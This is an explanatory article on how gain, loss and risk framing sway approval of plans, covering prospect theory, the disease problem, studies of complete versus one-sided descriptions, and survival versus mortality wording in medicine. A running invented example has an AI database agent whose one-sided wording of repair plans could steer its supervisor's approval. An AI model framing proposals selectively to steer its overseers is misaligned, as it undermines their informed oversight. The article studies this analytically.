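# How Gain, Loss and Risk Framing Affects Approval of Proposed Plans

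## How a proposal's wording can change without its facts changing

A frame is one of several ways of describing the same option or outcome. A framing effect is a difference in people's choices or judgments that comes from which frame they were given. Psychologists have studied framing effects since the early 1980s, usually by describing the same decision to two groups of people in different words and comparing their answers. These effects matter wherever one party (the proposer) puts forward a plan and words its description, and a person (the approver) accepts or refuses it. The proposer may be a doctor, a government department or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out steps, sometimes after a person approves them.

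Here is an invented example. An AI agent that maintains a company's database reports to its supervisor that a fault has damaged 600 customer records. It has two repair plans and can run only one of them. Any record that the plan fails to restore is gone for good. The agent could describe the plans in either of two ways:

| | In terms of records saved | In terms of records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Saves 200 records for certain | Loses 400 records for certain |
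| Plan B | Has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving none | Has a 1/3 chance of losing none and a 2/3 chance of losing all 600 |

Both columns give the supervisor the same facts, because saving 200 records out of 600 means losing 400. The example is modeled on a disease-outbreak problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Most people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about lives lost.

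### Description invariance

Standard theories of rational choice assume that a supervisor who prefers plan A after reading one column would also prefer it after reading the other. This assumption, that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice, is called description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, listed it among four main principles behind expected utility theory, under which people should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. They ranked the principles by how hard each is to reject. Many theorists had already dropped the rule that people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option they take, and a few had dropped transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). Invariance and dominance (the rule against taking an option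 that is worse in some respect and better in none) looked essential. Invariance seemed so basic that theorists mostly built it into their models without stating it.

Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the chooser would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem. The principle then requires the same choice under both descriptions, even from someone who has not stopped to reflect. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) gives a test that an experimenter can use, in which people who recognise two descriptions as equivalent when they see them together should answer them alike when they see them apart. By this test, we can say that a supervisor who picks plan A from one column and plan B from the other falls short of a standard the supervisor accepts, without deciding which plan is better.

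People would satisfy invariance without effort if they converted every description into one standard form before judging it. Vision does something like this. A white circle still looks white and circular from a sharp angle in dim light, though its image on the eye is closer to a grey ellipse. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people do not do this automatically when they make decisions, so a reader of "saves 200 records" does not reliably think of the other 400. The right standard form is also not always obvious. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether people should judge a public health policy by overall mortality, by mortality from disease in general or by deaths from the one disease under study.

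### Three types of framing

By the late 1990s, studies had produced mixed results on whether positive or negative wording had more effect. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* that researchers had used the word "framing" for several different manipulations, which they sorted into risky-choice framing, attribute framing and goal framing.

Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble as either gains or losses, which affects people's willingness to take a risk. The damaged records are an example of this framing.

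Attribute framing describes one property of a thing in positive or negative terms, which affects how people evaluate the thing. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reviews the standard example, in which people rated ground beef labeled "75% lean" as less greasy, better in quality and better tasting than beef labeled "25% fat". The difference appeared even when people tasted the meat after reading the label.

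Goal framing means encouraging an act by describing either the benefits of doing it or the drawbacks of not doing it, and the choice affects how persuasive the message is. In one experiment that Flusberg and colleagues describe, female college students read a booklet about either the benefits of getting the human papillomavirus vaccine or the drawbacks of not getting it. The booklet about the drawbacks raised intentions to get vaccinated only among students who reported several sexual partners and rarely used contraception.

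These types also call for different measurements. In *Extending decision making competence to special populations*, a pilot study of people on the autism spectrum, participants saw one wording in one session and the other in a second session. The measure of attribute framing was the difference between two ratings of something like quality. For risky-choice framing, it was the difference between two ratings of how strongly the person preferred the gamble to the sure thing. A large difference in quality ratings is not evidence about appetite for risk. Attribute framing also requires neither a gamble nor a second option, so it is relevant to an approver who is considering a single plan.

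### Same facts, selected facts and changed circumstances

People use the word "framing" for much more than rewording the same facts. Whether a framing effect counts against someone's rationality depends heavily on which meaning is intended, because only logically equivalent descriptions test description invariance, the principle that preferences shouldn't change with the way options are described.

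Two descriptions are logically equivalent when each follows from the other, given what the reader already knows. "Saves 200" and "loses 400" are equivalent for the supervisor because she knows that 600 records are damaged and that no record will survive unless the plan restores it. They would not be equivalent for a reader who lacked either fact.

The usual experimental wording is a little looser than this. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* notes that the certain option in the standard gain version says what happens to 200 people and leaves out the other 400, while the loss version describes the 400 and leaves out the 200. Researchers have written many variants that fill these gaps in different places, and the effect grows, disappears or reverses depending on the details. The paper finds that the effect persists when the two versions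 cover the same aspects of the options and leave nothing out. Still, some of the effect of the standard wording could come from what readers assume about the people it leaves out.

Descriptions can also differ in which facts they select or emphasise. Flusberg and colleagues quote the political communication scholar Robert Entman, who describes framing as "selection and salience", meaning that a writer picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable to promote a certain view of the problem or a certain remedy. They give the example of a Twitter exchange from August 2020. *The Economist* had posted that 91% of Americans viewed the US Postal Service favourably despite its billions in losses. A user replied that the Postal Service is a service, so it costs money, and that nobody describes the military's budget as a loss. A reader could accept every figure in the exchange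 and still form a different attitude from each post, because the posts prompt different comparisons.

In the database case, the agent might truthfully write either that plan A needs no downtime or that the 400 lost records belong to the newest customers. A supervisor who would approve after reading only the first statement and refuse after reading only the second is being consistent, because the two statements contain different information. With goal framing, a message about the benefits of a vaccine and one about the harms of going without it may state the same facts or different ones, and a reader has to compare the texts to find out.

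The context of a description can change while its wording stays the same. In *Risky choice framing by experience*, Kühberger (2021) distinguishes framing by wording from a change in the level that people compare outcomes with. He cites a lottery experiment in which some people started with nothing and chose between sure and risky gains, while others started with the most they could earn and chose between sure and risky losses.

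Experiments on animals can't vary wording, so they vary what the animal expects. Marsh and Kacelnik trained 14 starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven when they pecked a key. They then offered the birds a choice between four pellets for certain and an equal chance of two or six. All of these amounts are gains for a bird that expects one pellet and losses for a bird that expects seven. According to Kühberger, the starlings' choices resembled those of humans in framing experiments, as did the choices of apes, monkeys and rats in similar studies, though researchers dispute whether this shows that animals frame outcomes.

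For the supervisor, context might be an earlier repair that has already destroyed 300 other records, or a "92% confidence" score displayed next to plan A. The earlier loss changes the supervisor's situation. The confidence score adds a claim about the plan, and the claim may be accurate or worthless. Either could sway the decision for good or bad reasons, but a supervisor who changes their answer has not violated description invariance, because the two decisions differ in more than their description.

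### Prospect theory

The leading explanation of risky-choice framing is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979. It divides a decision into two phases. The person first forms a picture of the options, their outcomes and their probabilities, and then values each option as it appears in that picture. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman revised the theory and estimated the parameter values that researchers still use most.

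Everything in the theory starts from the reference point, the level from which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. "Saves 200 records" suggests a reference point at which all 600 records are already gone, so plan A is a gain of 200. "Loses 400 records" suggests a reference point at which the database is intact, so plan A is a loss of 400. The value function then turns gains and losses into subjective value:

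```
v(x) = x^α            if x ≥ 0
v(x) = −λ · (−x)^β    if x < 0

α = β = 0.88,  λ = 2.25
```

Here x is the outcome measured from the reference point, positive for gains and negative for losses. The value a person attaches to it is v(x), which is zero at the reference point. The exponents α (for gains) and β (for losses) control how fast value grows in size as the gain or loss gets bigger. Because both are below 1, each further unit counts for a little less than the one before, so the step from 0 to 100 records matters more than the step from 500 to 600. This diminishing sensitivity pushes people towards a sure gain over a gamble with the same average result, but towards the gamble when the outcomes are losses.

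The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. At 2.25, losing a given amount counts two and a quarter times as heavily as gaining it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how large a possible win they would need to accept a gamble with even chances of winning and losing. The median participant wanted $61 to risk losing $25, and $202 to risk losing $100. When every outcome under comparison is a loss, λ multiplies all of them and drops out of the comparison, so it matters most for plans that might either improve things or make them worse.

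Probabilities go through a function of their own:

```
w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)    for gains,   γ = 0.61
w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)    for losses,  δ = 0.69
```

The stated probability is p, and w⁺(p) or w⁻(p) is its weight in the choice. The parameters γ and δ set how far the weights differ from the probabilities. If both were 1, each weight would equal p. At the estimated values, small probabilities get too much weight and moderate and large ones too little, while impossibility and certainty keep their weights of 0 and 1. This is called probability weighting, and it can occur even when people judge the odds correctly. The participants could read the chances on the screen, yet their choices implied a median value of $14 for a 5% chance of winning $100 and only $78 for a 95% chance.

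If an option has only one nonzero outcome, its overall value is the weight of that outcome's probability multiplied by the outcome's value, w(p) · v(x). With several possible gains, the weight of each is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing better. Losses work the same way, using the chance of doing at least that badly and the chance of doing worse.

The estimates deserve some caution. They are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money over three one-hour sessions, for a flat fee of $25. When the students saw the same gamble in a later session, their valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average. Tversky and Kahneman considered the weighting formula a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities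 or ignore them altogether. The experiment didn't involve decisions about customer records or lives, so the estimates are better for working out the direction and rough size of an effect than for predicting what one approver will do.

The theory's formulas also apply only once a person has a reference point, and Tversky and Kahneman conceded that they had no formal theory of how people arrive at one. Their earlier paper attributed it partly to how a problem is presented and partly to the decision maker's norms, habits and expectations. A database engineer who takes intact records for granted may therefore count losses from 600 however the agent words the proposal. The theory describes how people choose without prescribing those choices.

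### Approving a plan is not the same as choosing one

In a typical risky-choice experiment, the participant compares two options described by a researcher with no stake in the answer. An approver is in a weaker position because the proposer has already decided which plan to put forward, which facts to mention and which reference point to suggest. Flusberg and colleagues' version of the disease problem casts the reader as a mayor whose health minister presents the programmes, but even the mayor has two programmes to compare. The supervisor of an AI agent may get one line: "Plan A saves 200 records. Approve?" The message doesn't mention an alternative plan or the other 400 records. Kahneman and Tversky recommended describing a decision in more than one way to see whether a preference holds up, but the supervisor can do that only if they know there were 600 records in total. The agent's wording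 may also hint at what it expects or favours, which researchers call information leakage. Refusal has consequences too, and if the message omits them, the supervisor has to guess what will happen to the records if they refuse.

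## Choosing between a certain result and a gamble

The damaged database scenario is modelled on the best-known problem in framing research. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the US was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group read about lives saved (the gain frame) and the other about deaths (the loss frame).

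| | Gain frame (152 students) | Chose it | Loss frame (155 students) | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | "400 people will die" | 22% |
| Gamble | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving nobody | 28% | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that all 600 die | 78% |

Support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the description changed from lives saved to deaths. Each student saw only one version, so the results don't show who would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

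### The prospect-theory calculation

If lives saved count as gains and deaths as losses, the prospect-theory formulas and median parameters that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 give the four options these values:

```
Gain frame
  Certain option:  v(200)            = 200^0.88            ≈  105.9
  Gamble:          w⁺(1/3) · v(600)  = 0.3360 × 278.5      ≈   93.6

Loss frame
  Certain option:  v(−400)           = −2.25 × 400^0.88    ≈ −438.5
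  Gamble:          w⁻(2/3) · v(−600) = 0.5636 × (−626.5)   ≈ −353.1
```

The certain option has the higher value in the gain frame, and the gamble has the higher (less negative) value in the loss frame, matching most students' choices.

The two results have somewhat different causes. In the gain frame, a probability of 1/3 gets a weight of almost exactly 1/3, so probability weighting has almost no effect. The certain option is preferred because of diminishing sensitivity, which makes the value of saving 600 people only about 2.6 times that of saving 200. In the loss frame, diminishing sensitivity alone would make the gamble slightly better, at about −418 compared with −439 for the certain option. Most of the gamble's advantage comes from underweighting the 2/3 probability that everyone dies.

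The calculation predicts which option people will prefer in each frame, but not what percentage will choose it. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that prospect theory does not account for error, so read strictly, it predicts that everyone will take the certain gain and nobody will take the certain loss. About a quarter of the students did otherwise. A statistical test would reject that prediction, just as it rejects an even split.

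### Results that are certain only on a condition

People give extra weight to an outcome that is certain. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with small sums of money, telling participants that one in ten would play for real. In one group, 78% preferred a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45. In another, 58% preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice has the same payoffs as the first but a quarter of the probabilities, so under expected utility theory the ranking should not change. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "certainty effect" for the finding that cutting an option's probability by a given proportion reduces its appeal more when the option was certain than when it was already uncertain. The 1992 parameters reproduce both majorities, valuing the $30 option at 19.9 and the $45 option at 17.3 in the first choice, and at 5.8 and 7.4 in the second.

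A third group played a game in two stages. They had a 75% chance of winning nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they would get either a certain $30 or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose between these options before the game began. Overall, they were choosing between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, the same choice the second group had. Yet 74% chose the $30, similar to the share among people for whom it really was certain. They had apparently ignored the first stage because it was the same for both options.

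Tversky and Kahneman named this the pseudocertainty effect and also found it in choices about loss of life. Respondents were told that a disease was dangerous only if a particular virus carried it, and that the chance of this was 10%. In that event, one programme meant "a sure loss of 75 lives" and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. People chose as if the loss of 75 were certain, though its overall probability was 10%.

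A supervisor might be told, "Plan A will certainly save 200 records, provided the backup is readable." If the backup has a 60% chance of being readable, the plan has a 60% chance of saving those records, so "certainly" is misleading.

### How large the effect is

The 50-point gap of 1981 is about twice what later research usually finds. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, pooled 230 effect sizes from 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants. Across a wide range of designs, it found an average difference between frames of 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). For problems closely modeled on the disease problem, a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies found that 63% of people chose the certain option when it was a gain and 41% when it was a loss, a gap of 22 points.

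More recent estimates are mostly higher than the 1998 one. *A meta-analytic review of framing effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) found an effect of 0.437 for risky-choice framing in studies published between 1997 and 2003. Kühberger reports that he and a colleague repeated his meta-analysis in 2018, correcting for studies that went unpublished because they found no effect. The new estimate was 0.52, although such corrections normally shrink an effect.

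Two large datasets avoid much of the bias from selective publication. The Many Labs project, which ran the same experiment at many sites and counted every result, found an effect of 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found 0.61 on a closely related measure.

The effect also varies fairly little with the details of the choice. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues ran a set of small experiments that varied what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amount, the probabilities and how the probabilities were written. The frame moved choices by about 26 points on average. The effect also occurs with real payoffs, though in one experiment that Kühberger describes, it appeared only with the larger sums. When the sums were small, people gambled in both frames.

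The standard wording almost certainly shifts choices. Researchers disagree much more about why, and much of their disagreement is about information missing from the description of the certain option.

### The missing half of the certain option

The standard certain option specifies what happens to only some of the 600 people, while the gamble specifies what happens to all of them in either outcome. Three explanations of the framing effect start from this difference, and each predicts that the effect will disappear when the certain option also specifies what happens to everyone.

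In ordinary speech, a person who says that a job will take three days may well mean at least three. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants chose between programmes for 600 people at risk in a war zone, then reported how they had understood the number in the certain option. It meant "at least" 200 saved or "at least" 400 dead to 64% of them, and only 30% took it as exact. Saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400, so the two versions described different programmes to those who read the number as "at least", and the frame affected choices only in that group.

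Mandel then completed the option to account for all 600 people, so that it read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". The share of "at least" readings dropped to 24%, and the frame no longer affected choices.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd applied to framing in 1991, people decide using the simplest gist that still distinguishes the options. In the gain frame, the certain option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will be saved". People prefer saving some to saving nobody, so they choose the certain option. In the loss frame, they prefer nobody dying to some people dying, so they choose the gamble. The exact numbers hardly matter because the options are equal on average. Stating the certain option's full outcome adds "some people will not be saved" to its gist. That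 compares badly with the gamble's chance of people being saved, so each option now has one contrast in its favour, and the two cancel out.

The explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015, is simpler still. In this account, choices depend only on whether the stated outcomes are good, bad or mixed. The gamble is mixed in both frames, while the certain option is all good in the gain frame and all bad in the loss frame. The account assumes that people prefer good to mixed and mixed to bad, so they choose the certain option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. When the description is complete, both options are mixed and these preferences should disappear.

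Prospect theory doesn't predict this. It doesn't specify what readers infer about the people a description leaves out, or how they treat a phrase like "will not be saved".

### Deleting parts of the gamble

Researchers can also test these explanations by shortening the gamble. An outcome in which nobody is saved has a value of zero in prospect theory, so leaving out "a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved" should change nothing. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that the effect will disappear, because without that clause both options boil down to "some people will be saved". Kühberger and Tanner tried this in 2010 with 558 people and four environmental scenarios, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, summarise their results:

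| Description of the gamble | Chose the gamble, gain frame | Chose the gamble, loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30% | 61% |
| Without the "nobody saved" or "nobody dies" part | 52% | 48% |
| With only that part | 23% | 78% |

Deleting a clause from the gamble that should carry no value eliminated a 31-point framing effect, and keeping only that clause raised the effect to 55 points. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,119 participants in China, and again in further experiments that varied the probabilities and made one option better on average. This pattern is hard to explain with prospect theory alone. It fits the explicated valence account as well as fuzzy-trace theory, since the shortened gamble is as purely good (or bad) as the certain option.

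The "at least" explanation has less support. If the effect depends on people reading 200 as a minimum, writing "exactly 200" should remove it. In Mandel's test, the share choosing the certain option was 58% in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame with the usual wording, and 59% and 43% with "exactly". The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people in each group, that drop could easily have been chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. They also report that their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. Some readers probably do take the number as a minimum, but the effect seems to occur even without that reading.

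### Every combination of complete and incomplete descriptions

Most of these experiments compared a few hand-picked wordings. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested every combination. Each option's description can mention its good side, its bad side or both, which makes nine combinations per frame and 18 in total. Pairing each gain version with each loss version gives 81 possible framing effects. The standard problem is a mismatched pair because its certain option mentions only the good side in the gain frame and only the bad side in the loss frame.

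Their preferred model quantifies the explicated valence account. A description scores +1 if it gives only the good side, −1 if it gives only the bad side, and 0 if it gives both.

```
pull towards the gamble  = valence of gamble − valence of certain option

predicted framing effect = (pull in loss frame − pull in gain frame) / 2

Standard wording:  ((0 − (−1)) − (0 − 1)) / 2 = 1
Complete wording:  ((0 − 0) − (0 − 0)) / 2    = 0
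```

DeKay and Dou gave one of the 18 versions to each of 906 online participants and 521 students, who made four choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The valence scores predicted much of the variation in choices, but the frame had a considerable effect beyond that. The effect appeared even when both options were complete, where every version of the theories they tested predicted no effect. However, that last comparison included only 97 people, and the certain option always came first on the page, which can inflate the effect.

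DeKay dealt with both problems in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, a repeat of the experiment with 1,697 US adults. He randomised the order of the options and gave 477 people complete descriptions. These are four of the comparisons, showing the share of choices that went to the gamble:

| Certain option | Gamble | Gain frame | Loss frame | Difference |
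|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: good side in gains, bad side in losses | Both sides | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 points |
| Both sides | Both sides | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 points |
| Good side only | Bad side only | 11.3% | 20.7% | 9.4 points |
| Bad side only | Good side only | 62.0% | 82.3% | 20.3 points |

With complete descriptions, the effect was a little over two fifths of its standard size in percentage points. DeKay and Dou's poster covering all three samples, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, put it at half in log-odds. Earlier studies had mostly found no effect with complete descriptions, perhaps because typically fewer than 100 people read them, too few to reliably detect an effect this small. Differences in country and procedure may also have played a part.

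The last two rows of the table show that a proposer can greatly change how many people choose the gamble without changing the frame. In the gain frame, the gamble's share rose from 11% to 62% when people read a different side of each option. A mismatched pair can even reverse the framing effect. In the gain version in the bottom row, 62% chose the gamble, compared with only 21% in the loss version in the row above it.

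Even the standard wording didn't produce the textbook reversal in this sample. The loss frame made people more willing to gamble, but they still chose the certain option slightly more than half the time.

DeKay attributes the leftover effect to the word "not". The complete gain version uses "will not be saved" for the 400 people who "die" in the complete loss version. If "will not be saved" feels less bad than "die", and "will not die" feels less good than "saved", a complete description would still seem positive in the gain frame and negative in the loss frame. In the best-fitting model, "400 people will not be saved" had a valence of −0.23 instead of −1. Averaging that with the +1 for the 200 saved puts the certain option at about +0.39 in the gain frame and, by the same reasoning, −0.39 in the loss frame. The predicted effect is therefore 0.39 of the standard one, close to the 0.42 in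 the table.

DeKay added this model after registering his plans and fitted it to the same data, which would normally be a reason to doubt it. But with the value from the new sample, it was the only one of the eight models he compared that also accounted for the leftover effect in the two older samples.

### A plan summary that states both outcomes

For the database, a complete summary might say that plan A restores 200 of the 600 damaged records and permanently loses the other 400, while plan B has a 1/3 chance of restoring all 600 and a 2/3 chance of losing all 600. If the supervisor responds as DeKay's participants did, a summary like this should more than halve the influence of the frame. In his experiment, the share choosing the gamble fell from 47.5% to 34.9% in the loss frame and hardly changed in the gain frame. An approver who has read only about losses is therefore most likely to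 decide differently after seeing the complete summary.

The summary above says "loses the other 400", where DeKay's gain version would say 400 are "not saved". If he is right about the word "not", describing both outcomes in plain words should reduce the framing effect more than using a negation for one of them. Kühberger cites a 2001 experiment by James Druckman that provides a little evidence for this. The certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. It isn't clear whether the second number or the second verb was responsible, and none of DeKay's 18 versions combines the two verbs in this way.

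Both plans also need complete descriptions. When DeKay's participants read both sides of the certain option but only the good side of the gamble, they chose the gamble 44% of the time in the gain frame and 64% in the loss frame. When both descriptions were complete, the figures were 25% and 35%. A proposer who discloses the 400 records that plan A loses but mentions only plan B's chance of saving everything makes the gamble look better than the standard one-sided wording does.

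## Survival rates and mortality rates in medical decisions

Medical researchers have taken the kind of rewording used in the disease problem, which is about strangers in an imaginary outbreak, and tried it on choices that patients face themselves. The simplest case is attribute framing of a single treatment. People are more likely to accept a treatment when told that its five-year survival rate is 80% than when told that its five-year mortality rate is 20%. The best-known medical experiment was more complicated, because it asked people to choose between two treatments whose risks fall at different times.

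### Surgery or radiation for lung cancer

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read how many of 100 patients would be alive at three points in time, and others read how many would be dead:

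| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery kills some patients immediately but leaves more of them alive after five years. Tversky and Kahneman give these overall results:

| | Survival frame (247 people) | Mortality frame (336 people) |
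|---|---|---|
| Chose surgery | 82% | 56% |
| Chose radiation | 18% | 44% |

The framing effect was at least as large among experienced physicians and statistically trained business students as among clinic patients. *Puzzle*, a short retelling on a statistics teaching site, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery in the survival frame and 50% in the mortality frame. But it reduces the problem to a 90% survival rate in the first month, which makes the experiment look like simple attribute framing.

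Some later papers report that 75% and 58% of participants chose surgery under the two frames. The two sets of figures probably cover different groups, since Tversky and Kahneman's come from only 583 of the 1,153 participants, and McNeil and colleagues also varied whether people saw the treatments' names and whether they read the probabilities above or life expectancies. In all three populations, surgery was more attractive when people knew which treatment it was, and when they read life expectancies. Neither result counts against description invariance, because the versions gave people different information. Someone who learns that a treatment is surgery can draw on what they know about operations, and nobody can work out a life expectancy from survival at three dates alone.

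### Which treatment is the gamble?

If surgery is the risky option because patients may die on the operating table, then survival wording made people more willing to take a risk, whereas describing options by lives saved in the disease problem made them less willing. Psychologists therefore call the medical result a reverse pattern.

Which treatment is riskier depends on the time horizon. More patients die in the first year with surgery, but more die within five years with radiation, and neither treatment has a certain outcome. If survival falls in a straight line between the reported figures, patients live an average of about 2.8 of the first five years with surgery and 2.9 with radiation. Surgery leaves 12 more patients in every 100 alive at five years, so a patient could reasonably choose either.

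The experiment may have more in common with attribute framing, applied to several figures at once. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. Diminishing sensitivity would produce this. Putting the number of patients into the value function from prospect theory, and leaving out the loss-aversion multiplier because it would scale every death figure equally, gives radiation these advantages over surgery:

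```
                 Mortality frame               Survival frame
After treatment  10^0.88 − 0        ≈  7.6     100^0.88 − 90^0.88 ≈  5.1
One year         32^0.88 − 23^0.88  ≈  5.3     77^0.88 − 68^0.88  ≈  4.7
Five years       66^0.88 − 78^0.88  ≈ −6.3     22^0.88 − 34^0.88  ≈ −7.1
```

Radiation does better in the mortality frame at all three dates, which matches the direction of the result. But this comparison treats the number of patients as the outcome. Someone thinking about their own odds would weight the probabilities instead, which predicts the opposite effect. With the 1992 parameters, going from certain survival to a 90% chance reduces decision weight by 0.29, while going from no risk of death to a 10% risk adds only 0.17. Prospect theory therefore explains the result only if people think of the figures as numbers of patients rather than as their own odds.

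### Adding up the deaths

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, offer a simpler explanation, that many people misread the mortality figures. These are running totals, so the 66 deaths after five years include the 32 after one year. Listeners usually expect each number to add new information, which the philosopher Paul Grice included among the norms of conversation. A reader who adds the three figures for each treatment gets 108 deaths per 100 surgery patients and 101 per 100 radiation patients, which makes radiation wrongly seem safer in the long run as well. The survival figures are harder to misread this way, because the 68 people alive after a year are obviously among the 90 who survived the operation.

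Macchi and Zulato tested this in three experiments in Italian. The second compared the running totals with a version that gave the new deaths in each period ("22 more", "34 more"). The third used only the mortality frame and added a version that stated the deaths within each interval.

| Experiment | Format | Chose surgery, survival frame | Chose surgery, mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (150 students) | Running totals | 81.3% | 20.0% |
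| 2 (180 students) | Running totals | 64.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 | New deaths ("22 more") | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| 3 (430 people online) | Running totals | Not tested | 17.0% |
| 3 | New deaths ("22 more") | Not tested | 68.5% |
| 3 | Deaths within each interval | Not tested | 59.1% |

The first experiment included 50 medical students and 50 statistics students, and the frame had a large effect on both groups. Some participants noticed that the deaths added up to more than 100 but chose a treatment anyway. In the third experiment, 52% of those who read running totals thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% for each of the other formats. Of the people who chose radiation after reading running totals, 45% cited its long-term results as a reason, although those results are worse than surgery's.

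This is good evidence that misreading caused most of the effect in Italy, but weaker evidence that it did so in the 1982 study. The Italian mortality groups chose surgery only about 20% of the time, far below the original 56%, so their version may have been easier to misread. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the original text stated how many patients "die by the end of" each period, which is fairly clear. Macchi and Zulato's translated problem used a form closer to "will have died by". The test in which the framing effect disappeared was also small, with 90 people reading the "22 more" format. Its result is compatible with a true effect of up to about 20 points in the usual direction.

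If this explanation is right, giving figures for separate intervals should remove the framing effect, because readers have nothing to add up wrongly. The evidence is mixed. Macchi and Zulato cite one earlier study that found an effect with intervals and another that did not. In *The effects of framing on decision making*, Stoner (2007) gave the lung cancer problem to 108 people over 60. Of these, 36 decided alone and the rest discussed it in pairs. People deciding alone showed the effect only when they read life expectancies, while pairs showed it with running totals and with intervals, but not with life expectancies. Much of that variation could be chance, since there were only 36 decisions in each condition, but the study does not support the idea that a clearer format always removes the framing effect.

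The supervisor of a database agent could make the same arithmetic mistake. A supervisor who reads "The migration loses 10 records in the first hour, 32 by the end of the day and 66 by the end of the week" might add the three figures and expect 108 lost records instead of 66. Replacing the last two figures with "22 more" and "34 more", then stating the total, would prevent this, even if it didn't remove every effect of the frame.

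### Reviews of patients and doctors

*Describing treatment effects to patients* (Moxey, O'Connell and colleagues, 2003) reviewed experiments that gave people equivalent information about treatments in different forms. In the pooled results, people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival figures as when they read mortality figures (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). McNeil's 1982 shares of 82% and 56% give a ratio of 1.46, which is typical of the studies that followed. Stoner notes that the review found the same preference for positive wording in choices about invasive or toxic treatments.

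The effect was weaker in the better-designed studies and in those that looked at actual decisions. Moxey and colleagues did not conclude that it disappeared in those studies, but the ratio of 1.51 comes mostly from people imagining an illness. A patient with a real diagnosis can ask questions, take a few days and talk to other people, any of which might weaken the effect of how the odds were first worded.

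The evidence on doctors has a bigger gap. McGettigan, Sly and colleagues (1999), in *The effects of information framing on the practices of physicians*, found randomised trials of doctors' opinions and intentions, but no study of what they did in clinical practice. That gap still seems to be open. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), from the American College of Physicians, reports a later study in which framing influenced doctors as much as patients. But the study measured how beneficial a treatment seemed, and doctors may prescribe differently from how they answer a questionnaire.

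In the 2011 study, absolute survival rates made the treatment's benefit seem smallest, and a relative reduction in mortality made it seem largest. Suppose that 96% of patients survive on a new drug and 94% on the old one. These survival rates look almost the same, but the corresponding mortality rates, 4% and 6%, look further apart. Survival figures can therefore make a single treatment more acceptable while making its advantage over another treatment look smaller, as they did with radiation's immediate advantage over surgery. People judged the benefit most accurately when they saw absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction in mortality together.

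A broader review found less. In the Cochrane review *Framing of health information messages* (2011), Elie Akl and colleagues combined studies of health consumers and graded how far the evidence could be trusted. For attribute framing, they reported these differences in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference between frames | 95% confidence interval | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
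| Understanding | 0.58 better with negative wording | 0.22 to 0.94 | Low |
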